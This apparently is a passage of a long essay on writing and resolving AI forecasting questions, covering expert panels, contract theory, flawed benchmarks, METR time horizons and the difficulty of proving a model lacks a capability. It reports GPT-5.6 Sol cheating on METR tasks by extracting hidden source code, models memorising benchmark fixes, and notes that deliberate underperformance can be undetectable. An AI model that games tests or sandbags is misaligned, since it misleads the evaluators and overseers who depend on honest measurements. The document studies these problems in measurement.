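These numbers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not an even chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which happens around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

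The judges may be harder to find than the forecasts imply. A survey that runs for three years can't supply a panel in 2057, so someone will have to keep recruiting panelists, and the people they choose will affect the answer.

### The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI dropped

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI once depended on a question of this kind. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights covered only pre-AGI technology. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces how the companies planned to tell when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which is too loose for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would be reached when OpenAI's systems could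 generate about $100 billion in profits.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or the end of 2030, whichever came first.

The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI controlled whether there would be anything to verify. OpenAI also had a financial reason to declare early, and Microsoft had a reason to hope the panel would reject the declaration. An independent panel is a sensible way to handle their opposing interests, though its usefulness depends heavily on who appoints it.

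The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published nearly the same text. Neither announcement mentions the panel, and both Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* conclude that the AGI clause is gone. They are very probably right, because the payments and Microsoft's licence now run to fixed dates, so a verdict from the panel would change little.

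A question written in late 2025 about whether the panel would verify AGI by 2030 would probably now resolve No, for reasons unrelated to AI. A question writer who relies on somebody else's panel should therefore specify who decides if that panel no longer exists.

### Contracts about things nobody can describe

Economists have studied a similar problem in incomplete contracts, whose terms don't depend on future events as fully as the parties would like. A common explanation is that nobody can describe in advance everything that might happen. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this inability alone need not leave the parties worse off. The parties care about events because of what they gain or lose from them. If they can put probabilities on those payoffs, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs now and fill in the physical details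 later.

It is difficult to get them to fill in the details honestly. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) shows one way to do it. Suppose a seller will develop a product that nobody can describe yet. Once it exists, the buyer and seller both know what it is worth to the buyer, but a court doesn't. The contract requires the buyer to announce this value and sets a price that rises with it, so the buyer is tempted to understate it.

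Suppose the product is worth 100 to the buyer, who announces 60. The seller can challenge the announcement. The buyer then pays a fine and must either buy at 80 or buy nothing. Someone who valued the product at 60 would buy nothing, but this buyer gains 20 by buying, which exposes the lie. If the buyer buys nothing, the challenge fails and the seller pays a penalty of twice the fine. The seller therefore challenges only lies and the buyer does better to tell the truth, so the contract doesn't have to describe the product.

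The argument needs several assumptions:

- The parties can assign probabilities to their future payoffs.
- Both of them later learn the true values, even if a court can't.
- An outsider can check afterwards whether a proposed action is feasible.
- If two situations differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's preferences, the best contract treats them alike.
- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate, or else they dislike risk.

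Oliver Hart and John Moore challenged the assumption about renegotiation in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and Ilya Segal made a related argument the same year. As Maskin explains the objection, the seller's penalty has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who received it would profit from making fair challenges fail. But just before the seller pays, both parties would rather split the money than give it away. If the buyer expects a large enough share, lying becomes attractive again. In Hart and Moore's model and in Segal's, there are so many possible situations that the parties do no better with such a mechanism than with no contract at all.

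Maskin proposes replacing the penalty with a gamble, in which a coin toss decides whether the seller pays the buyer a large sum or receives one. The buyer gains nothing on average and so has no incentive to make a fair challenge fail, but a seller who dislikes risk still wants to avoid the gamble. Maskin concedes that the argument relies heavily on people's ability to foresee their payoffs. Tirole (1999) discusses a tension in this literature between assuming that people are rational and assuming that contracts are costly for them to write.

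Forecasters know exactly what they will score if the judges rule Yes or No. Their whole task is to estimate the probability of each ruling, which is harder. Maskin and Tirole's result is therefore a good reason to think that a missing description doesn't by itself ruin a question, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has no idea how the judges will rule.

Forecasting sites could still adopt paid challenges. A forecaster who disputes a ruling could pay a deposit to have a second panel review it, and get back more than the deposit if that panel reversed the ruling.

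### When a new answer turns up

Judges may also face an answer nobody listed. Suppose a question asks which technique will dominate AI research in 2035, a forecaster gives A 50%, B 30% and C 20%, and then somebody invents D. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for updating probabilities, doesn't help much, because it applies to possibilities the forecaster already had in mind.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case in a 2013 paper on what they call reverse Bayesianism. The old possibilities lose probability to the new one but keep their relative odds. If the forecaster gives D 20%, the other 80% is split 5:3:2, so A gets 40%, B 24% and C 16%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability D should get.

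An "anything else" option lets the forecaster set some probability aside, for example A 45%, B 27%, C 18% and anything else 10%. If D appears but doesn't look very promising, the forecaster might give it 7 of those 10 percentage points, leaving 3% for techniques still unknown and the other answers unchanged. If D looks strong enough to deserve 25%, the reserve is too small. With 3% still kept for the unknown, A, B and C share the remaining 72%, and under the rule they get 36%, 21.6% and 14.4%. The rule keeps the listed answers in proportion, but the forecaster still has to judge how large the original reserve should be.

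The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality doesn't always require this rule. They seem to be right, because if D is a cheaper replacement for A and does nothing that B does, A should lose more than B.

The judges also have to decide whether D is new or a version of A. A version of A would count towards A's 45%, while a new technique would belong under "anything else". A question with a catch-all answer should therefore name the person who will classify new techniques.

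### Forecasting a verdict

When judges will decide the answer to a question, forecasters are predicting what the judges will decide. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Their report originally presented the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of a world closest to that scenario, rather than as a forecast of the panelists' choices.

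titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that the panel will say so anyway. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

Asking for a percentage of panelists changes the answer again. In titotal's example, 49 of 57 panelists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 13 would choose it if progress weren't. Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP used, the best answer is the average of those two results, weighted by the probability of each case. That comes to a little over a third of the panel, a result the forecaster doesn't expect in either case. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal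 Expert AI Panel"* objects that such an answer doesn't reveal anyone's probability for a scenario. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended asking forecasters to predict the panel's vote, which can be scored even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that even a forecaster who would call any outcome rapid progress can usefully predict what his peers will say. titotal would ask forecasters for both their own view and a prediction about the panel. This seems best, since most readers want the first and the second can be checked.

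The gap matters most for unlikely events. Suppose a panel misjudges 10% of the events that happened and 10% of those that didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 2% chance should then give a Yes verdict an 11.6% chance (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1). Of that 11.6%, 9.8 percentage points come from the panel wrongly ruling Yes.

### How much panels agree

There is little direct evidence on how often panels agree about AI questions. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts. But people who make different forecasts may still agree about the outcome once they see it.

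Peer review is a closer comparison. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two independent committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 39%. In a 2021 repeat with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on about 23%.

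"Good enough to publish" is a loose standard, a bit like "generally intelligent". Clearer criteria would probably help judges agree. The automated resolvers that Bosse and colleagues tested seldom disagreed, but they shared a model, which makes agreement more likely.

Larger panels help if the judges make independent mistakes. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of fifteen more than 99%. The gain is smaller with real experts, because they read the same papers and talk to each other. There is also no gain in accuracy unless the question has a right answer.

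Adding judges doesn't help if all their standards shift together. The computer scientist Larry Tesler observed that people treat intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. If he was right, a panel in 2050 might refuse to call a system AGI even if a panel today would have done so. The institute guards against part of this problem by comparing AI with how well professionals worked in 2025, so the standard shouldn't rise when lawyers get better tools. But judges in 2050 will need good records of that 2025 work, and somebody has to collect them now.

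To detect a change in standards, the current panel can rule on written descriptions of a few imaginary systems. Later judges can rule on the same descriptions before they see the real case. If they are much stricter than the first panel, the standard has moved.

Judges can also have an interest in the answer. Experts often work for AI companies or hold shares in them, and LEAP panelists forecast their own panel's votes. One vote rarely matters on a large panel, but it can decide the result on a committee of three. If a committee of Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus had voted in September 2026 on whether AGI existed, their public statements suggest they would have voted two to one for Yes. Replacing Huang with Mike Knoop of ARC Prize would probably have reversed the result.

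### What delegation repairs and what it hides

Delegation works best when the judges will know something the writer doesn't. Judges in 2035 can see which tests the laboratories use and whether a new one measures the same ability as an old one. They can also look into things nobody tried. In 2019, a council could have asked a few laboratories about Angry Birds. That would have been cheaper than paying one to try it, but less conclusive.

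A vote is much less useful to people who disagree about what general intelligence is. It gives them an official answer, but a 51% majority produces the same Yes as a 99% majority, and neither result shows whether the judges disagreed about what the machine can do or about what "general intelligence" means. Publishing the count and each judge's definition would show the size of the majority and the source of any disagreement, so the 2019 council's rule that members need not give reasons seems like a mistake.

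Missing evidence is easier to overlook, because a council can always produce a number. If its estimate of Chinese spending were several times too high, the site would still score every forecast against it as if it were a measurement. The site should let judges answer that they can't tell, and annul the question when they do.

The question "Will most members of a named panel agree in 2050 that some AI system is conscious?" would resolve on time, because it only requires a vote. Whether any system is conscious might remain unresolvable in principle, even if the panel were unanimous.

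## Benchmarks and measurements that fail before the deadline

Most question writers would rather use a published test score than a panel's vote, because a score depends less on judgment. But a score can only settle a question if someone keeps running the test, the marking is sound, and the test stays hard enough for the newest models. AI tests often stop meeting these conditions within a year or two. During 2026, OpenAI gave up on two widely used coding tests, the research organisation Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in a leading mathematics test, and METR began to run out of tasks that were hard enough.

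### A medal that nobody awards

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which chatbots tried to pass for human. Its founder, Hugh Loebner, offered a silver medal for the first program to fool the judges in typed conversation, but nobody won it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened on 24 September 2021. Five forecasters answered, and their median was July 2031. The question was due to close in March 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous after 33 days.

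The likely reason is that the contest had already ended. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the organisers last held it in 2019, in a new format without judges, so the question had lost its source of evidence before anyone forecast on it. A very literal resolver could have chosen "after 2100", since a contest that no longer exists can't award a medal. But that would have rewarded people for predicting the organisers' decisions, when most readers would have thought the question was about chatbots.

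A better-known question also depends on the medal. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which now asks about the first "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize"
- score 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
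- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

This question is only hard to resolve, because the words "of the type" cover any similar test, which anybody can run. In the traditional finals, four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning one chatbot and one human, and a chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. A few volunteers could repeat this in an afternoon.

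However, even a chatbot indistinguishable from a person would miss the silver medal in almost a third of contests. Each judge could only guess and would be wrong half the time, so the chance that at least two of the four judges guess wrong is (6 + 4 + 1)/16, or about 69%. It is therefore unclear what "reliably" passing such a test means. The organizers could fix this by using many more judges and setting a pass rate slightly below 50%.

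In July 2022 Metaculus opened a substitute question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which doesn't depend on any one prize. This is usually the better approach, because somebody else can run the test if the original organisation stops, provided the description is complete enough to follow.

### Tests with wrong marks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a report of a problem and has to change the code to fix it, and hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and filtered out the bad ones.

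Many flawed problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

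OpenAI also found that models from three companies had been trained on some of the answers. Given a short snippet of one problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human-written fix exactly. The same worry applies to the SAT condition in the Metaculus question, because AI companies rarely publish their training data, which leaves outsiders unable to count the exams in it.

Suppose someone had asked, "Will any model score 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2026?" About 82 of the 138 audited problems were flawed, so at most 418 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 83.6%, are sound. A model needs to pass 450 to reach 90%, so it would have to pass at least 32 flawed problems by guessing hidden details or remembering them. The question could still resolve without dispute, but a Yes would partly measure the model's memory.

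OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. A careful question writer in March 2026 might have named it as the fallback in case SWE-bench Verified went out of use. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company also audited SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

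OpenAI reviewed the 731 public tasks in two ways. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a group of engineers found 249. The best models were scoring 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Since some flaws raise scores and others lower them, nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI also competes on both tests, which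 is a reason to have its audits checked independently.

Epoch AI repaired its FrontierMath benchmark instead of abandoning it. The benchmark consists of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, in four tiers of difficulty. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Of the original 350 problems, it corrected 135 and removed 12.

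The correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. Such errors are therefore more likely to affect questions about reaching a particular score than questions about which company's model will lead.

Tier 4, the hardest tier, originally had 50 problems, and Epoch corrected or removed 19 of them. If the old answer key was wrong on all 19, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62%. The question "Will any model score above 70% on Tier 4?" would then almost certainly resolve No on the old version, however good the models became, but could easily resolve Yes on the new one.

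Epoch still makes the old version available, so that question can be resolved under either reading, as long as the writer specifies which version counts. The latest corrected version is better for most purposes, even though forecasters then have to allow for future corrections.

### One model with two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which keeps only its notes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps its hidden reasoning.

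The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had found a similar gap with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

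The question "Will any AI model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" doesn't specify a test harness. Astra scored above 90% with the Provider Adapter harness, so the answer is Yes if that harness counts. If only the Standard harness counts, the question is still open, because Astra scored 62.7% with it. Further testing of Astra wouldn't help, because both scores are already known and the only disagreement is about which harness counts.

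A convention would settle which harness's score counts. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter harness to see how well a model does with its own developer's features. It now publishes both results with labels, so new questions can name one. For an older question that names neither, the fairest choice is probably the harness behind the official leaderboard when the question opened, because forecasters could have looked that up. This rule also keeps a resolver from deciding the answer by choosing a harness after seeing both scores.

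Press reports wouldn't have helped. Many outlets, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%.

### A scale that runs out

METR estimates time horizons by giving a model more than a hundred tasks that skilled people have mostly done against the clock. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A simple form of the curve is

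p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

If a model fails many of the longest tasks, the data show roughly where the curve crosses 50%. If it passes nearly all of them, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. Suppose the curve's slope, b, is 1 and a model succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks. Then h, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, is 64 hours. If it succeeds on 85% instead, h is about 91 hours. One extra success in every 20 attempts adds 27 hours to the estimate, although the model has never been tested on a 64-hour task.

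To try to stay ahead of this problem, METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, with 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). It also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. In its February progress report, METR (2026) considered the new set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything. On 8 May it added a notice to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

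Past estimates can also change. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the estimated 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% correction would lower an estimate of 15 hours to 12, which would change the answer to a question with a threshold of 13 hours. A question about time horizons should specify whether it resolves on the first published estimate or the latest corrected one.

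Longer tasks would extend the scale, but somebody has to write them and pay skilled people to spend days on each. Until those tasks exist, a question writer can make "above 16 hours" the top range of answers, because it is easier to tell whether a model has passed 16 hours than whether it has reached 20 or 200.

### Did GPT-5.6 Sol pass 24 hours?

Suppose someone had asked in early June 2026, "Will METR report a 50% time horizon above 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol?" The question specifies a model, a source and a number, and with a deadline it would look as sound as most questions on forecasting sites.

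On 26 June METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts at nearly seven working weeks. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and several of its most informative long tasks have no data left. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

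The answer to the 24-hour question therefore depends on details that its writer may not have thought about.

| What the criteria rely on | Answer |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate by its standard method | No (11.3 hours) |
| The estimate without the cheating attempts | Yes (71 hours) |
| The estimate with cheating counted as success | Yes (over 270 hours) |
| Any estimate that METR publishes | Yes |
| The bottom of the interval around the standard estimate | No (5 hours) |
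| An entry in METR's public tracker | No, unless METR adds one before the deadline |
| An estimate METR calls robust, with annulment if there is none | No answer, unless METR publishes one before the deadline |

The original wording doesn't determine which of these applies. No is the most defensible answer, since METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours. But a forecaster could fairly reply that METR also published two estimates above 24 hours, or that it endorsed none of these numbers. METR's policy is to publish an estimate on the tracker only once it can endorse it, and the tracker had no entry for the model in mid-August. Careful readers could easily disagree about the answer, which is Metaculus's usual reason for annulling a question.

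A rule for counting attempts that involve cheating would settle what METR reported but not how capable the model is, because each way of counting has a weakness. Counting such an attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding it removes evidence mostly where METR already has the least.

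The two extreme estimates are still useful. If METR closed the loopholes and reran the same tasks, each attempt that had involved cheating would become an honest success or an honest failure, so the new estimate should fall between 11.3 and 270 hours, apart from chance variation. That range leaves the 24-hour question open. A question about 8 hours would have resolved Yes under all three ways of counting, although the standard estimate's interval extends down to 5 hours.

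A repaired test could therefore narrow the answer, provided METR still has access to the model. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.6 Sol before METR had enough long tasks, METR could no longer measure it. METR also suspects that the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a rerun would have to keep the wording the same or report what had changed.

The developer may also have some control over the evidence. METR did this evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. A question about what METR will *report* can therefore resolve No because a company kept a result private.

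### Fallback clauses and what they cost

A fallback clause specifies what happens if the main source fails. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* has several. It relies on Long Bets, a site for long-term public wagers, where Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet on whether a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. If Long Bets no longer exists, an equivalent test counts. If the result is still ambiguous, the market may resolve by agreement among Manifold's moderators or be cancelled.

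The word "equivalent" is the problem. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that people who chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a human picked the model as the human 73% of the time. A trader on another Manifold market, *AGI When?*, called this strong evidence that AI could pass a full Turing test or soon would. But the conversations lasted five minutes, and that market requires at least two hours. A fallback clause should therefore list the features a substitute must share with the original test, such as length and the judges' skill.

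Even a clear fallback changes what people are forecasting. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that some model will pass a test by the deadline and a 30% chance that the organisers will stop running the test first. Suppose also that the two events are independent.

- If the question resolves No whenever the test ends, the best forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.
- If an easier test takes over, one that a model has an 80% chance of passing, the best forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 66%.
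- If the site annuls the question, the best forecast is still 60%, but there is a 30% chance that nobody gets a score.

Anyone who quotes one of these numbers without reading the clause could be badly misled about what the forecaster thinks of AI. Annulment looks like the cleanest choice only because the example assumes that tests end for reasons unrelated to model performance, but publishers often retire a test because models have become too good for it.

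Suppose there is a 50% chance that models become good enough to pass. If they do, there is a 60% chance that the publisher retires the test before anyone records a pass. This gives a 20% chance of a recorded pass, a 30% chance of an annulment, and a 50% chance of a No. Annulled questions aren't scored, so the best forecast is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Forecasters who give strong models a 50% chance would therefore appear to think them unlikely.

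A question writer can add a separate answer for the case where the publisher retires the test because models have become too good for it. This makes the criteria longer, and people may not read them all, but it keeps some of the fastest progress on record.

A fairly short version of the METR question would be "This question resolves Yes if METR's latest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, published by 31 December 2026 and counting cheating as failure, is above 8 hours. An estimate counts even if METR calls it unreliable. If METR publishes no such estimate, the question is annulled." This version would resolve even if METR never fixes its scale, but a Yes would leave open whether the model can handle a 24-hour task.

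## Why the absence of a capability is harder to establish than its presence

Even a sound test can miss something a model is able to do. A single proof from GPT-6 Astra is enough to show that it can prove a theorem, but if it fails, somebody with a better prompt or a bigger budget may still get the proof from the same model later. Questions about what AI can do are therefore much easier to resolve Yes than No.

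### One success and any number of failures

"The model can do X" can be read as "some method of elicitation gets X from the model". Elicitation means the prompting, tools, training and effort that people use to get a model to show what it can do. One success with one method is enough to establish the claim. "The model can't do X" means that no method would work, which is harder to establish because a failure shows only that the method used didn't work, and there is always another method to try.

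The words "some method" need limits, or the claim becomes trivial. Almost any model will produce a proof if the prompt contains it, and enough further training can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before. A question writer might allow any prompt and any standard software, but no further training and no hints from people who know the answer.

The writer also has to decide how often the model must succeed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". One success doesn't quite meet that standard, because it could be luck. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts a task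 as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two separate attempts.

A claimed success also has to be checked. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had instead found solutions that other people had already published. Still, people can finish checking a claimed success, but they can't try every method that might produce one.

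### Four kinds of claim

Formal learning theory is the study of which questions observation can settle, and how. It grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher who helped develop it, writes in *Learning theory and epistemology* (2016) that learning problems can be easy, hard or unsolvable.

In the theory, observations arrive one at a time, forever. *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference* uses the example of a device that prints 0s and 1s without end. For an AI model, we can write 1 for each attempt that succeeds and 0 for each that fails. Whether a claim is true depends on the whole string, but people only ever see the beginning.

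The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) sorts claims by what such a beginning can show. The AI examples here are new.

| Kind of claim | What it means | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | If the claim is true, a finite number of observations will eventually prove it | "Some attempt will get a proof of this conjecture from GPT-6 Astra" |
| Refutable | If the claim is false, a finite number of observations will eventually disprove it | "Nobody will ever get this chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions" |
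| Decidable | Both of the above | "GPT-6 Astra will prove this conjecture within its next ten attempts" |
| Decidable only in the limit | Some way of guessing eventually settles on the right answer, but no finite number of observations proves or disproves the claim | "All but finitely many future models will pass this test", if we know that eventually all will pass or all will fail |

In the encyclopedia's standard example, one white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens proves it. Similarly, one success can verify the claim that a model can do something, but no number of failures can refute it.

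A guesser can still get the right answer eventually by saying No until a success turns up, then switching to Yes for good. This takes at most one change of mind. But if the right answer is No, the guesser never finds out that it is, because the next attempt could always succeed. The encyclopedia quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. A forecasting site needs such a signal because it has to score the forecasts at some point.

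The last row of the table is harder still. If the first hundred models fail the test, they could all be exceptions, and so could the first hundred to pass. The encyclopedia's example about black and white swans gives a rule that works anyway. The guesser starts with either answer and changes it only when more than 70% of the cases so far support the other answer. Eventually the exceptions run out and the guesser stays with the right answer.

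Unless we know that the models will eventually all pass or all fail, no method of guessing is sure to settle on the right answer to "Will the failures ever stop?" New models could keep passing until the guesser says that the failures have stopped, then keep failing until the guesser says that they never will, and so on. The guesser would either switch answers forever or get stuck on a wrong one. The question is therefore unsolvable in Kelly's sense, but adding a deadline makes it solvable, since only finitely many models will come out before any given date.

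The theory also assumes that someone makes the relevant observations. If nobody ever tries the method that works, the string contains only 0s, even though the model has the ability. Testers could in principle avoid this by trying every one-word prompt, then every two-word prompt, and so on. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 ten-word prompts, which is far too many to try.

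### What a hundred failures show

Failed tests are still evidence, because they put an upper limit on a model's plausible success rate. Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of succeeding at a task and makes 100 independent attempts. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p ≈ 0.03. If all 100 do fail, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% limit after n failures and no successes is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures.

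A success rate of 3% can still be very useful. Somebody who makes 100 attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of at least one success, which may be all they need if they can recognise a correct answer. A correct password or formal proof is easier to recognise than correct medical advice.

The limit also applies only to the tester's method. If all 100 attempts used the same badly worded prompt, they show only that this prompt rarely works. They aren't 100 independent tests of the model, because one mistake could explain every failure. A harness that throws away the model's notes could also make every attempt fail.

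Most AI tests use far fewer than 100 attempts per task. McFadyen and colleagues made five under each set of conditions, which is a large number for the field. If all five fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 45%.

A model may also underperform on purpose. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), this can be impossible to detect from the behaviour of the unaltered model.

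### Sixty-eight open problems

A recent mathematics test shows how much the answer can depend on the method. In September 2026 Epoch AI released 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or studied, all still open in August. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program checks the proof. There is therefore little doubt that an accepted proof is correct, as long as the Lean version of the conjecture matches the original.

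Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. Each got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
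|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra could solve Problems 74 and 126 within the standard budget every time. Every solution of the other three cost more than $300, so repeating the standard test might never have found them. The five solutions took over $220,000 of computing in total, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run.

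Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two groups of numbers have the same total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) have this property. Erdős conjectured that N must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that N can be as small a fraction of 2^n as you like.

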